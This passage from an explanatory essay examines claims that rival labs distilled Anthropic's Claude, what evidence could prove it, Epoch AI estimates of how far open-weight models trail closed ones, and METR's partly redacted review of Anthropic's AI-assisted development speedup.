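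Both sides agree that distillation is a standard method but disagree about who may use it on whose model. Fortune (2026) questioned where the line falls between illicit use and normal industry practice. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

The factual claims also need different kinds of proof. Anthropic can see the requests that reach its servers, and it says it traced them through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It can't see what happened to the answers. It would need a rival's training data to show that the rival trained on them, and a version of the rival's model trained without them to show that they made the model better. Nobody independent has published the server logs or training records behind the latest claims. Similar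 wording in two models' answers doesn't prove that one trained on the other's, because both may have learned from the same web pages, some of which another model wrote.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. This might have shown whether distillation from Claude was the main source of its rivals' progress. If it was, their models should have begun to fall behind on the skills they had been copying. But according to sources cited by IBTimes UK, the Chinese laboratories turned to OpenAI's models when Claude became harder to use. Martindale also notes that developers can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, and that buying these records is much harder to block. So if the rivals kept up, it could be because they didn't need distillation or because they got the data elsewhere.

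### How far behind open models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, whose weights anyone can download, is a rough public measure of how quickly abilities spread. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

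OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the same gap in points can correspond to different delays, depending on how quickly the leading models were improving. The scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. The range for GPT-5.5, released three days later, was 155.4 to 165.8, so the two ranges overlap.

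The delay also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate that open models were about three months behind in overall ability in October 2025. They were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months behind in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

None of these figures isolates the effect of distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The four-month figure can't settle the disagreement. Suppose a laboratory working entirely alone would be ten months behind. It would be four months behind if published research saved it three months, hiring experienced people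 one and distillation two, but also if published research saved five, hiring one and distillation none.

Published research may be spreading faster as AI systems get better at using it. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a result with the original code is much easier than rebuilding a method that a company has kept secret, but it could help a follower check sooner whether a new idea works.

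Business decisions also affect the comparison between open and closed models. OpenAI and Google have released open models that are weaker than their best closed ones, and Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models but sells others only as a service. A company may also finish training a model months before releasing it, so the leaders could be further ahead than they appear from public scores.

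The timing of access could help researchers tell whether rivals catch up through distillation or through their own research. A rival can do its own research at any time, but it can't distil a model until it can obtain that model's outputs. If a leading company used a new model only internally for six months, rivals that matched it during that time couldn't have done so by distilling it. If they caught up only after it went on sale, and mainly on skills that customers could query, distillation would look more important. To run this test, researchers would need to know when companies finished their internal models and how good those models were.

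Companies rarely provide that information, and even invited reviewers can't publish everything they see. For a report in November 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI help. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the AI systems helped by sharing what they had learned or just by doing more work.

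Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and might give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, rivals could adopt some of Anthropic's gains from a written description, and the company keeps those gains to itself by not publishing one.
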